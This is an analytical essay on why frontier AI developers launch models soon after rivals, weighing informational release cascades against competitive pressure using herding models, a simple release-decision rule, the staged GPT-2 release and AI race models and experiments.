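# Why AI Developers Release Models Soon After Their Rivals: Telling Learning About Safety from Competitive Pressure

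## What a release cascade is, and why launches close together do not prove one

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A launch by one company often comes within weeks of a comparable launch by another, sometimes within hours, and commentators usually assume the second is a reaction to the first. A follow-on release is a launch that comes soon after a rival launches a comparable model, whatever its cause.

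Developers may launch models close together because of a release cascade, in which each developer takes its rivals' launches as evidence that launching is safe. Several companies could then take a risk that each would have refused based on its own test results. But other causes would produce similar launch dates.

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5. In *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan (2026) read the timing as a sign of heated rivalry, awkwardly soon after the heads of both companies had called for a slower pace at the frontier. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*, gave a similar reading in the headline, where OpenAI "counters" Anthropic. That reading may be right, but the facts in Nolan's article also fit others. OpenAI often follows a flagship model with cheaper versions, and it had released its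 flagship GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Both companies credited efficiency gains for their lower prices, and both faced the same cost-conscious business customers. Building, testing and pricing a model also takes much longer than a few hours, so a rival's launch that day could at most have changed the release date of a model that was already finished.

### Releases, safeguards and safety frameworks

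"Release" can mean several different things. In a limited preview, a developer gives a small group of chosen users access to the model. With paid access, customers use the model through an app or a programming interface while it stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, cut people off or withdraw the model. With downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it produces), anyone can copy the model and alter its protections, and nobody can recall the copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, also considers a mixed policy in which selected defenders get the model before the public does. The head start is useful only if the defenders have their protections running before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

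A model that goes through two of these stages has two release dates, so anyone comparing dates has to choose one. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) offers one definition. Under that law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is testing. The law also defines "frontier developer" more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments no later than the launch.

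Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as misuse filters, vetted access, monitoring, and protection of the weights against theft. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The commitments in these frameworks are mostly conditional. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security, restrict use and monitor in real time if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon. Some frameworks go further, such as Meta's, which rules out releasing a model in its "high" risk tier.

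These frameworks do not fully settle the release decision independently of what rivals do. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, and that several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models had crossed a capability threshold, or that further testing might show they had. Those developers added safeguards as a precaution, but they still had to make a judgement on incomplete evidence, and a rival's launch could influence such a judgement.

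### A cascade is a claim about causes

Each developer has evidence about its own model's risk that nobody else sees, mainly unpublished test results. This evidence is its private signal. Its rivals see only that it launched the model. They can infer that the tests probably went well enough, and lower their own estimate of the danger from comparable models. This is informational learning, a change in a developer's estimate of risk caused by what a rival did or by what happened afterwards.

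Learning of this kind can be perfectly sensible. If a rival's comparable model has been on sale for three months and nothing bad has happened, that is decent evidence. A release cascade is a more particular and more worrying thing: a run of launches in which later developers release because earlier releases convinced them the risk was acceptable, even against their own evidence. (Economists have modelled how a string of visible choices can lead a newcomer to set aside what it privately knows.)

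The definition requires that learning cause the follow-on release. This means that without the rival's launch, the follower would have judged the risk higher and, for that reason, would have waited or added safeguards. Suppose a company's risk estimate drops after a rival's launch, but it would have released its model on the same day with the same safeguards anyway. Then learning did not cause the release. Or suppose the company would have waited, but only because it had no reason to hurry without a rival on the market. Then the rival's launch caused the release through competitive pressure, not learning.

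Research on business imitation draws a similar contrast between those two routes. *Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of imitation into two broad categories. In information-based theories, firms follow others that they believe are better informed. In rivalry-based theories, firms imitate others to keep up with them or to limit the rivalry between them. A release cascade belongs in the first category and competitive pressure in the second. Under competitive pressure, a rival's release increases the revenue, talent or influence that a developer would lose by waiting, but doesn't change the developer's estimate of the risk.

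This division needs one adjustment before it is applied to AI, because firms can learn from each other about things other than safety, and they mostly do. Asaba and Lieberman's earlier study, *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (1999), looked at new soft drinks in Japan. A producer of edible oils launched the first honey drink in 1985, and it caught on slowly. The much larger Suntory launched its own in 1986, many firms followed, and in 1989 alone 28 firms introduced one. On the informational reading, other firms took Suntory's entry as a sign that demand would grow. An AI developer might likewise follow a rival because the rival has shown that customers will pay for, say, an agent that runs errands. Such imitation is based on information about money rather than safety, so it does not make a release cascade.

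Three more explanations fall outside the two categories or sit awkwardly between them.

Marginal-risk reasoning is the argument that releasing a model adds little harm because a rival's model already makes the same harm possible. A developer can make this argument while still thinking its model is as dangerous as before. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies already describe their risk tolerance in these terms, and warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases. California's legislators allowed only a limited version of the argument. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form elsewhere, but the other source cannot be a foundation model (the broad class that includes frontier models), so a developer cannot use the exception by citing a rival's chatbot.

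The other two explanations involve no reaction to a rival. With shared readiness, several developers finish comparable models at about the same time because they draw on the same chips, methods and ideas. With a common shock, an outside event such as a government order changes several developers' release decisions at once. Something similar happens with soft drinks in Japan, where convenience stores change their shelves in March and September. Many new drinks appear in those two months, and a company could launch one then without having looked at its competitors.

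Launches would follow launches whether firms were competing, learning from each other or responding to the same outside event, so the pattern alone does not show which explanation is right. Asaba and Lieberman recognized this and looked at which firms followed which. They concluded that launches bunched together in brand-new product categories, such as honey drinks, largely because firms treated rivals' launches as information, while bunching in established categories, such as canned coffee, owed more to competition. It is not obvious whether a new AI model is more like a product in a new category or an established one, and the answer could well differ between capabilities.

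### A rule for the release decision

A simple rule puts the five explanations in one place. A developer with a finished model releases it when

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *H* < *B* + *L*

Here *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance that its model causes serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *s* is the share of it that a rival's model would cause anyway. *B* is the benefit of releasing, and *L* is the loss from waiting while rivals sell. The left side is the expected harm that this release adds, and the right side is what the developer gains by releasing now. *H*, *B* and *L* can be in any unit, as long as all three use the same one.

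Learning about safety affects *p*, competitive pressure affects *L*, and marginal-risk reasoning affects *s*. Shared readiness need not affect any of them, since it only determines when developers have a finished model to decide about. A common shock can change any of the terms for several developers at once. A safeguard such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests lowers *p*, but it also lowers *B* if it turns away legitimate customers.

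The rule closely resembles one in Commey's model, where a private laboratory picks the release policy with the highest value of profit minus χ times harm, and χ (chi) is the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account. Under that formula, the laboratory releases rather than waits if the extra profit exceeds χ times the extra harm, which is the same test. So *H* should be read as the harm the developer counts, which may be much less than the harm to the world. A rival's launch could even reduce *H*, if a company is blamed less for doing what others had done. Asaba and Lieberman mention a similar effect in business, where managers seldom lose their jobs for a mistake their rivals also made.

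The numbers in this table are invented, with *H* fixed at 100. The first row describes a developer that has finished its model and faces no rival. Each of the next three rows changes one term, as a rival's launch might. The last row starts again with a more profitable model.

| Situation | *p* | *s* | *B* | *L* | Added harm | Gain from releasing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival yet | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Wait |
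| Rival's launch lowers the risk estimate | 0.008 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | Release |
| Rival's launch makes waiting costly | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Release |
| Rival's model would cause most of the harm anyway | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | Release |
| More profitable model, no rival needed | 0.02 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Release |

An outsider sees the same launch in each of the last four rows. In the last row, the developer would have released its model as soon as it was finished. If a rival happened to finish a week earlier, the dates would make the developer seem to be reacting to that rival.

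Real cases are probably messier than the table, because one launch can change several terms at once. Suppose the rival's launch lowers *p* only to 0.015, raises *L* only to 0.3 and raises *s* only to 0.2. Together, these changes bring the added harm down to 1.2 and the gain up to 1.3, so the developer releases. If any one of the three were missing, it would keep waiting. Learning, competitive pressure and marginal-risk reasoning therefore all caused this release, and no one of them can be singled out as the real cause.

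The opposite problem comes up when the changes are large. If *p* falls to 0.008 and *L* rises to 1.5 in the same week, either change would be enough for a release, so the developer would still release under the pressure alone. By the definition above, learning did not cause the release, even though the developer sincerely changed its mind about the danger and might say so in public. This result is slightly uncomfortable, but it is right if the question is whether better information about risk would have stopped the launch.

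Nobody outside the company can observe these numbers. *p* depends heavily on the private signal, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of what they learn from their internal evaluations private. This raises the problem of identification, the statisticians' term for whether any amount of the available kind of data could distinguish one explanation from another. If we knew only the dates of a thousand launches, we might still be unable to tell the second row of the table from the third.

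These explanations call for different remedies. If developers follow each other out of a mistaken belief about safety, publishing test results or letting independent testers check them could stop the cascade, because a company that sees its rival's worrying results has no reason to find the launch reassuring. Such openness would do little if developers are releasing under competitive pressure. The developer in the third row of the table already believes the risk is 0.02 and releases anyway, so it needs a commitment or rule that also restrains its rivals. People seem to respond to each other similarly in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which the strongest behavioural predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous action, though this came from an exploratory analysis. If the launches merely coincided,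 a promise not to react to rivals would change nothing, and the only useful check is whether each model was fit to release.

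## The case that developers learn about safety from rivals' releases

In 1992, economists working separately showed how a line of sensible people can all make the same mistake even though, between them, they know enough to avoid it. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A is slightly more likely to be the better one (51% to 49%). Each person also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person infers that tip from the choice, and it cancels her own. That leaves only A's slight initial advantage, so she goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision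 she did. The same is true of everyone after them, so all 100 end up at A.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe the same mechanism. By their definition, a person is in a cascade when their action no longer depends on their private signal.

### Three developers with the same decision

Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have each finished a model of about the same capability. At first, each thinks models of this kind are as likely to be safe to release as not. Each runs its own tests, which give the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see whether the others have released their models, but not their test results. A developer releases its model if it thinks doing so is more likely to be safe than not.

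Ash goes first. Its tests go well, so it puts the chance of safety at 0.70 and releases.

Birch can infer that Ash's tests went well, because Ash would otherwise have held back. This puts Birch's estimate at 0.70 before it looks at its own results. A bad result would cancel Ash's good one and return the estimate to 0.50, which isn't high enough to release. A good result would raise it to 0.84. Birch releases, so everyone can tell that its tests went well too.

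Cedar therefore starts from 0.84. Its own tests go badly, which lowers its estimate to 0.70, but it releases anyway. Had the tests gone well, its estimate would have risen to 0.93 and it would also have released. Because Cedar releases in either case, later developers can't infer its bad result from the launch, and the next one starts from 0.84 as Cedar did.

The loss can be very large. Suppose Cedar and the seven developers after it all get bad results. All eight release their models, each believing the chance of safety is 0.70. Someone who saw all ten sets of results (two good, eight bad) would put it at about 0.6%. In this calculation, each good result multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3, and each bad one divides them by 7/3.

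The mechanism doesn't depend on the 50% threshold, which would be far too lax for a dangerous technology. If the developers all began 98% sure of safety and released only when they were more than 98% sure, they would make the same decisions in the same order, because each result would multiply the odds by the same factor. How developers treat a tie also makes little difference. In the 1992 version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person who is exactly undecided tosses a coin. Cedar then can't be certain that Birch's tests went well, so a bad result of its own leaves it 57% sure of safety instead of 70%, which is still enough for it to release.

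Following others slightly improves the average decision. With tests that are right 70% of the time, the coin-toss version ends in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time, while a developer relying on its own tests would be wrong 30% of the time. But developers that follow each other also tend to make the same mistakes. If release is dangerous, the probability that five developers would all release is about 0.2% if they ignore each other. It rises to 9% if they watch each other and use the same rule as Ash, Birch and Cedar, because two misleading results at the start are enough to make all five release.

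### What starts a cascade and what breaks it

A small difference in reputation can start a cascade sooner. Suppose everyone knows that Ash's tests are right 75% of the time, while the other developers' tests are right 70% of the time. After Ash's launch, Birch would put the probability that release is safe at 0.56 even with a bad result of its own, so it would release, and the cascade would begin one developer sooner. Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone in Ash's position a fashion leader. Later developers would learn more if Ash's tests were slightly worse than everyone else's, because Birch would then rely on its own results.

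Cascades are also easy to break. If an independent institute published one bad result, as reliable as a developer's own tests, the shared belief would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. If the next developer's own tests also gave a bad result, its belief would fall to 0.50 and it would hold back. The institute's result would have the same effect after thirty launches as after three, because the launches after Birch's added no evidence. A developer whose own tests were right more than about 85% of the time would also hold back after a bad result, however many rivals had launched.

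Unlike the diners, who had to choose in a fixed order, developers choose when to launch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which people may wait. In one, by Zhang (1997), nobody knows how good anyone else's information is. Those with the best information have the least to gain from waiting, so one of them eventually moves first, and everybody else follows immediately. A cascade could therefore produce a quiet period and then a burst of launches, but only among developers whose models were already finished. By the same reasoning, each of them has a motive to let someone else go first.

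It also matters whether developers can see each other hold back. Under the rule above, if Ash visibly refused to release, Birch's estimate would drop to 0.30 and a good result would raise it only to 0.50, so Birch would wait, and so would all the others. But AI companies rarely announce that they have shelved a finished model because of its test results. The 2021 review covers a model in which people see only how many others have adopted something, not how many considered it and declined. In that model, a cascade of refusals can't start, and in a large population a cascade of adoptions is certain, whether or not adopting is a good idea. This conclusion is weaker if people have some idea of how long others have had the option. A developer that knows its rivals finished comparable models months ago can take the lack of releases as a bad sign.

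Rivals also learn less from a yes-or-no decision than from a choice among several forms of release. If every small change in a developer's confidence slightly changed its release policy, rivals could infer its test results from the policy and no cascade would form. But adding a few options doesn't reliably help. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which signals are right 70% of the time and the penalty grows with the square of the error. When a halfway option is added to yes and no, the first person takes it regardless of their signal, and so does everyone after them. Something similar could happen with limited previews. If every developer with any doubts offers a preview, rivals can't tell from it how serious those doubts are.

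### Launches that would have happened anyway

The argument so far assumes that Ash launched because its tests went well. The main objection is that Ash might have launched whatever the tests showed, perhaps because it was losing customers or had promised its investors a new model.

Suppose Ash has a 0.8 probability of launching whatever its tests show, and otherwise follows them. If the model is safe, Ash launches with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. If it is dangerous, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Because a launch is nearly as likely in both cases, seeing one raises an observer's probability that the model is safe only from 0.50 to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.86), or about 0.52. If Birch's own test then gave a bad result, Birch's probability would fall to 0.32, and it would hold back unless it too had some other reason to launch.

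The table shows how quickly launches lose their value as evidence, assuming that all the developers are equally likely to launch regardless and all know this about each other.

| Chance of launching whatever the tests show | Belief in safety after one launch | Launches in a row needed before a bad test result no longer stops a release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 4 |
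| 0.8 | 0.52 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | Never |

Ten launches in a row is a lot in an industry with so few frontier developers. So if developers reason well, strong commercial motives should make release cascades less likely, because the more obviously a rival is launching for the money, the less its launch should reassure anyone. But if a developer that launches regardless of its results 80% of the time holds back, it must have had a bad result, usually an accurate one, and been free to act on it. Observers should then lower their estimate to 0.30, just as they would for a developer with no commercial motives.

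### Whether people make the discount

However, developers may not reason this well. Suppose that Ash and Birch were both 80% likely to launch regardless of their test results, but Cedar takes their launches as reliable signs that their tests went well. After a bad result of its own, Cedar puts the chance of safety at 0.70 and releases, when the correct figure is 0.34. After four such launches, the next developer to make this mistake would put the chance at 0.93 despite a bad result, when it should be 0.38. This error also means that one published bad result no longer breaks a cascade, because the developer thinks it is weighing one warning against four separate assurances.

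Laboratory experiments give some support to the reply. In most of them, the experimenter secretly picks one of two urns with different mixtures of coloured balls. Participants take turns to guess which urn it is, each after seeing one privately drawn ball and the earlier guesses. In *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) made participants decide whether to pay for a private signal, and found that they reasoned only a few steps about why others chose as they did.

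Grebe, Schmid and Stiehler (2006), in *Do Individuals Recognize Cascade Behavior of Others?*, tested the point more directly. Their 39 participants followed computer players whose decision rule had been explained to them, and had to answer questions about the rule correctly before starting. Participants then named the highest price they would pay to take part in each guessing game, which gave a rough measure of their confidence. Once one urn had two more of the computer players' guesses than the other, every later computer player copied the majority, so further matching guesses contained no information. Yet the pattern of prices named by more than two thirds of participants suggested that they hadn't noticed the copying.

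The mistake can hurt even people with good information. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, gave some participants signals that were right 86% of the time and let them watch a series of guesses by people whose signals were right 67% of the time. The better-informed participants should always have trusted their own signal. But when the guesses against it outnumbered those in its favour by four or more, the average participant followed the majority, and these participants would have earned more without seeing anyone else's guesses. A developer with excellent tests and several less careful rivals would be in a similar position.

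How well people learn from each other seems to depend on how many move at once. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018), each participant saw a private number and had to estimate the sum of everyone's numbers so far. When people moved one at a time, the right method was to add their own number to the previous person's answer, and 75% did so. When four people moved at a time, they also had to subtract some earlier answers to avoid counting the same numbers repeatedly, and few did this consistently. Most games ended with answers at least ten times too extreme, and participants would have done better on average by reporting their own number and ignoring everyone else. Several AI companies launching in the same month look more like the games in which four people moved at a time.

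Other experiments, however, suggest that people follow others less often than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 of them and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1. A rational player would do so at anything better than even odds. The odds that Cedar's bad test result was wrong were 7 to 3, so the average player in its position would only just have followed Ash and Birch. In the coin-toss version, where those odds are about 1.3 to 1, the average player would have trusted the test result and held back.

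Professionals might be harder to sway than students. In *Herding with and without Payoff Externalities*, Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005) ran an internet experiment with more than 6,000 people, including 267 consultants from an international firm. The consultants were somewhat more inclined to follow their own signals. The researchers also told some participants how much their predecessors had earned in earlier, unrelated rounds. Those participants were swayed by whoever had earned the most, although in theory the earnings were irrelevant. By analogy, a launch by the most admired AI company might influence rivals more than its testing justifies.

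These experiments don't fully answer the objection. In the standard version of these games, the players being watched earned money only by guessing correctly, so the experiments show only that people overlook copying, and a profit motive is much easier to spot. One of March and Ziegelmeyer's follow-up experiments suggests that people can also discount others' choices too much. When the earlier guesses came from other people instead of computers playing the rational strategy, participants wrongly assumed that those people had paid little attention to their own signals, so participants were too slow to learn from a few contrary guesses. An AI executive who thinks of rivals as reckless could easily make the same assumption. Naive inference therefore makes a release cascade possible among commercially driven developers, but the experiments don't establish that one is likely.

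### Learning from what happens afterwards

A developer can also learn from what happens after a rival's launch, as well as from the decision to launch. Months of use without visible harm are evidence of safety, even if the rival launched purely for the money.

The strength of the evidence depends on how soon harm would appear and whether anyone would notice it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a dangerous model would cause a visible incident within three months with a probability of 0.4, and that a safe model never would. An observer who began at 0.50 would raise their probability that the model is safe to 0.504 after three days without a visible incident, about 0.63 after three months, and about 0.89 after a year. If outsiders would notice the harm only 5% of the time, as might happen with careful use by an intelligence agency, three months without a visible incident would raise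 the probability only to 0.51.

A developer that launches a few days after its rival can't have learned much from how the rival's release turned out. Anything it learned about safety must have come from the rival's decision to launch, which is weak evidence when the rival had other reasons to launch. Learning is a more plausible explanation when a developer launches six months later, because it has had time to learn something substantial.

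Seeing the outcomes of earlier choices doesn't guarantee that everyone ends up making the right choice either. The 2021 review describes cascades that form and persist even when outcomes are visible, because people stop trying the alternative. If a run of releases is a mistake, the resulting harm eventually provides evidence of that, but no such evidence appears when developers mistakenly keep refusing to release. A rival's model may also have caused no trouble because the rival blocked dangerous requests and watched its users closely, in which case its record doesn't show that a similar model would be harmless without those precautions.

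As with the honey drinks in Japan, a launch can also teach rivals about demand, which has no bearing on *p*. The same goes for lessons about whether a technical approach works and what regulators will tolerate. If a government lets a rival's launch pass, other companies may conclude that they won't be fined for a similar one, while their estimate of the danger stays where it was. (Regulators' silence would be evidence about safety if they had seen the rival's test results and would have objected to bad ones.)

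### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a real example of these lessons mixed together. GPT-2 was a language model that generated paragraphs of text, and it came in four sizes. OpenAI released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February. It withheld the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written by OpenAI staff and outside partners, explains what gave the company the confidence to continue.

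OpenAI relied partly on observed use, monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse in public forums and only a few explicit plans. The people involved seemed to have little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by the May release. This is learning about safety from outcomes, and OpenAI said that finding real cases of misuse would affect the timing of later releases. It also acknowledged that monitoring public forums reveals little about governments and other highly skilled groups, which are the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse the model.

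OpenAI also saw people put GPT-2 to good use in tools for completing code, correcting grammar and writing fiction, and it cited this as a reason to release larger versions. These uses do support release, because they show its benefits, but they are not evidence that misuse is unlikely.

The outside partners contributed more evidence about safety. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model and how others could detect its output. A team at Cornell University studied how people respond to machine-written disinformation and found that each increase in model size did less to make the text harder for people to detect. This suggests that if OpenAI released the largest version, it would add less danger than the increase in size implied.

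Replications by other people also taught OpenAI that GPT-2 could be rebuilt and how much difference withholding it made, but gave OpenAI no reason to think the model was any less dangerous. A student at the Technical University of Munich reproduced GPT-2 and, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish the result. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy, since motivated people could rebuild the model whether or not OpenAI released it.

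By its own account, OpenAI learned about safety between releases over nine months, but it learned mostly from its own smaller models and from research it had arranged, so this wasn't a release cascade. The imitation that the report describes among other organizations was in the direction of caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. OpenAI's example may have influenced them, or they may have reached the same view of the risks independently.

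### Following rivals to protect a reputation

A release cascade is easy to confuse with copying done to look competent. In a model that David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published in 1990, managers copy earlier managers for that reason. Banerjee says his own model differs in its incentives. His diners bear the full consequences of their choices, whereas Scharfstein and Stein's managers are rewarded for convincing someone else, such as an employer, that they are right. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, also treat reputational effects separately from informational cascades.

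Cedar's chief executive might reason as follows. If Cedar holds back and its rivals' models turn out to be harmless, the board will wonder why its safety team raised a false alarm. If Cedar releases and something goes wrong, Ash and Birch will have made the same mistake, and nobody will single Cedar out. So Cedar releases, even though its chief executive may still believe the bad test result and think the model is dangerous. In the release rule, *H*, the harm that the company counts, has fallen, but *p* hasn't changed.

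Banerjee notes that reputational herding can arise in Scharfstein and Stein's model with only two people, whereas in his own model two people always do as well as their information allows. Scharfstein and Stein's model is therefore a better fit for an industry with a handful of leading companies. Seeing rivals' test results can stop a cascade, but against reputational herding, it may be more useful for Cedar's board to see Cedar's own results. A chief executive who overrode a documented warning could no longer pass the release off as an honest mistake that everyone made.

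## The case that competitive pressure drives follow-on releases

Cedar's chief executive might also release because customers are leaving for Ash and Birch, a simpler reason than reputation. The rivals' launches need not change anyone's mind about Cedar's bad test result. In the release rule, *p* stays the same while *L*, the loss from waiting, rises until releasing looks worthwhile.

Developers usually have to decide whether to finish a safeguard before releasing a model, and rarely whether to release it at all. Suppose a new misuse filter would take ten weeks to build and would lower *p* from 0.02 to 0.005. With *H* at 100, as before, the filter prevents 1.5 units of expected harm. If the developer loses 0.05 units for each week it waits, it loses 0.5 in total and builds the filter. If a rival's launch raises the weekly loss to 0.2, the total rises to 2, and the developer launches without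 the filter, fully aware of the danger. An equally effective filter that took only two weeks would still be worth building, so this kind of pressure should lead developers to drop slow safeguards before quick ones.

### Losing customers and losing influence

When a company delays a release, some of the losses are commercial, and the company itself bears them. Customers may build their products around a rival's model and not come back, investors may start to doubt the company's growth, and researchers may prefer to work for whichever company has the best model.

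Some developers also argue that they must stay at the frontier for the public good. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices work, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this works better for the leading company, which can pull the others up with more force. On this view, the world loses a careful developer's good influence when that developer falls behind, so even someone with no interest in money could release a model they thought was dangerous.

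The influence argument rests on more assumptions than the commercial one. It assumes that the developer is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and that its influence outweighs the harm its release does, including any harm from speeding up the field. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates everyone. He also says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a developer probably loses little influence by waiting a few weeks. The argument is therefore a decent reason to stay near the frontier for years, but a weak one for launching within days of a rival. Commercial pressure explains a quick launch better, because a company can lose a large contract in a week.

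### Cutting corners to win a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how much safety rational teams would give up to finish first. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

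A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can get much further ahead by skipping precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. The expected loss from the cut is ε/*n*, because the team's own precautions matter only if it wins. The gain and loss are equal when the safety level is μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete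 safety. Adding rivals makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to matter, but a cut in safety still improves its chances by as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. This table applies their formulas with μ set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
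|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and therefore a 70% chance of disaster.

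There are exceptions. If μ and *e* are both low, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. If skill matters a lot and capabilities are private, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team is then unlikely to win. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

A launch shows rivals how capable a company is. Under this model, it could therefore lead them to take more risks even if they learn nothing about safety from it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to stop release cascades by publishing test results, because the results of tests for dangerous capabilities also show rivals how close the race is.

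Teams in the model know exactly how dangerous their choices are, so they have nothing to learn about safety, and competition explains all of their risk-taking. But the model also assumes that only the winner builds anything, whereas an AI company that comes second still releases and sells its product. The model better explains why a company might cut corners before a launch than why one launch follows another.

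### People and language models in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put people in a similar position. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

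Only winners, including tied ones, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows the average earnings, calculated from these rules, of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
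|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 60%, a player does better by playing Safe if the rival plays Safe, but much better by playing Unsafe if the rival plays Unsafe. A winner who always plays Unsafe has a 60% chance of losing everything, whatever the rival plays. The rival's choice changes how much a player gives up by playing Safe, which is how *L* works in the release rule.

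The hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at 60% as at 90%, and their willingness to take gambles, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the regressions support this one.)

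The evidence that players reacted to each other comes from exploratory analyses. In the main regressions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. But the researchers had planned to use a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout. In that regression, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

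The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by 27% or 34%, depending on the regression. Only the larger estimate was statistically significant, and barely so. In simpler regressions, being further behind was associated with lower odds of an Unsafe choice.

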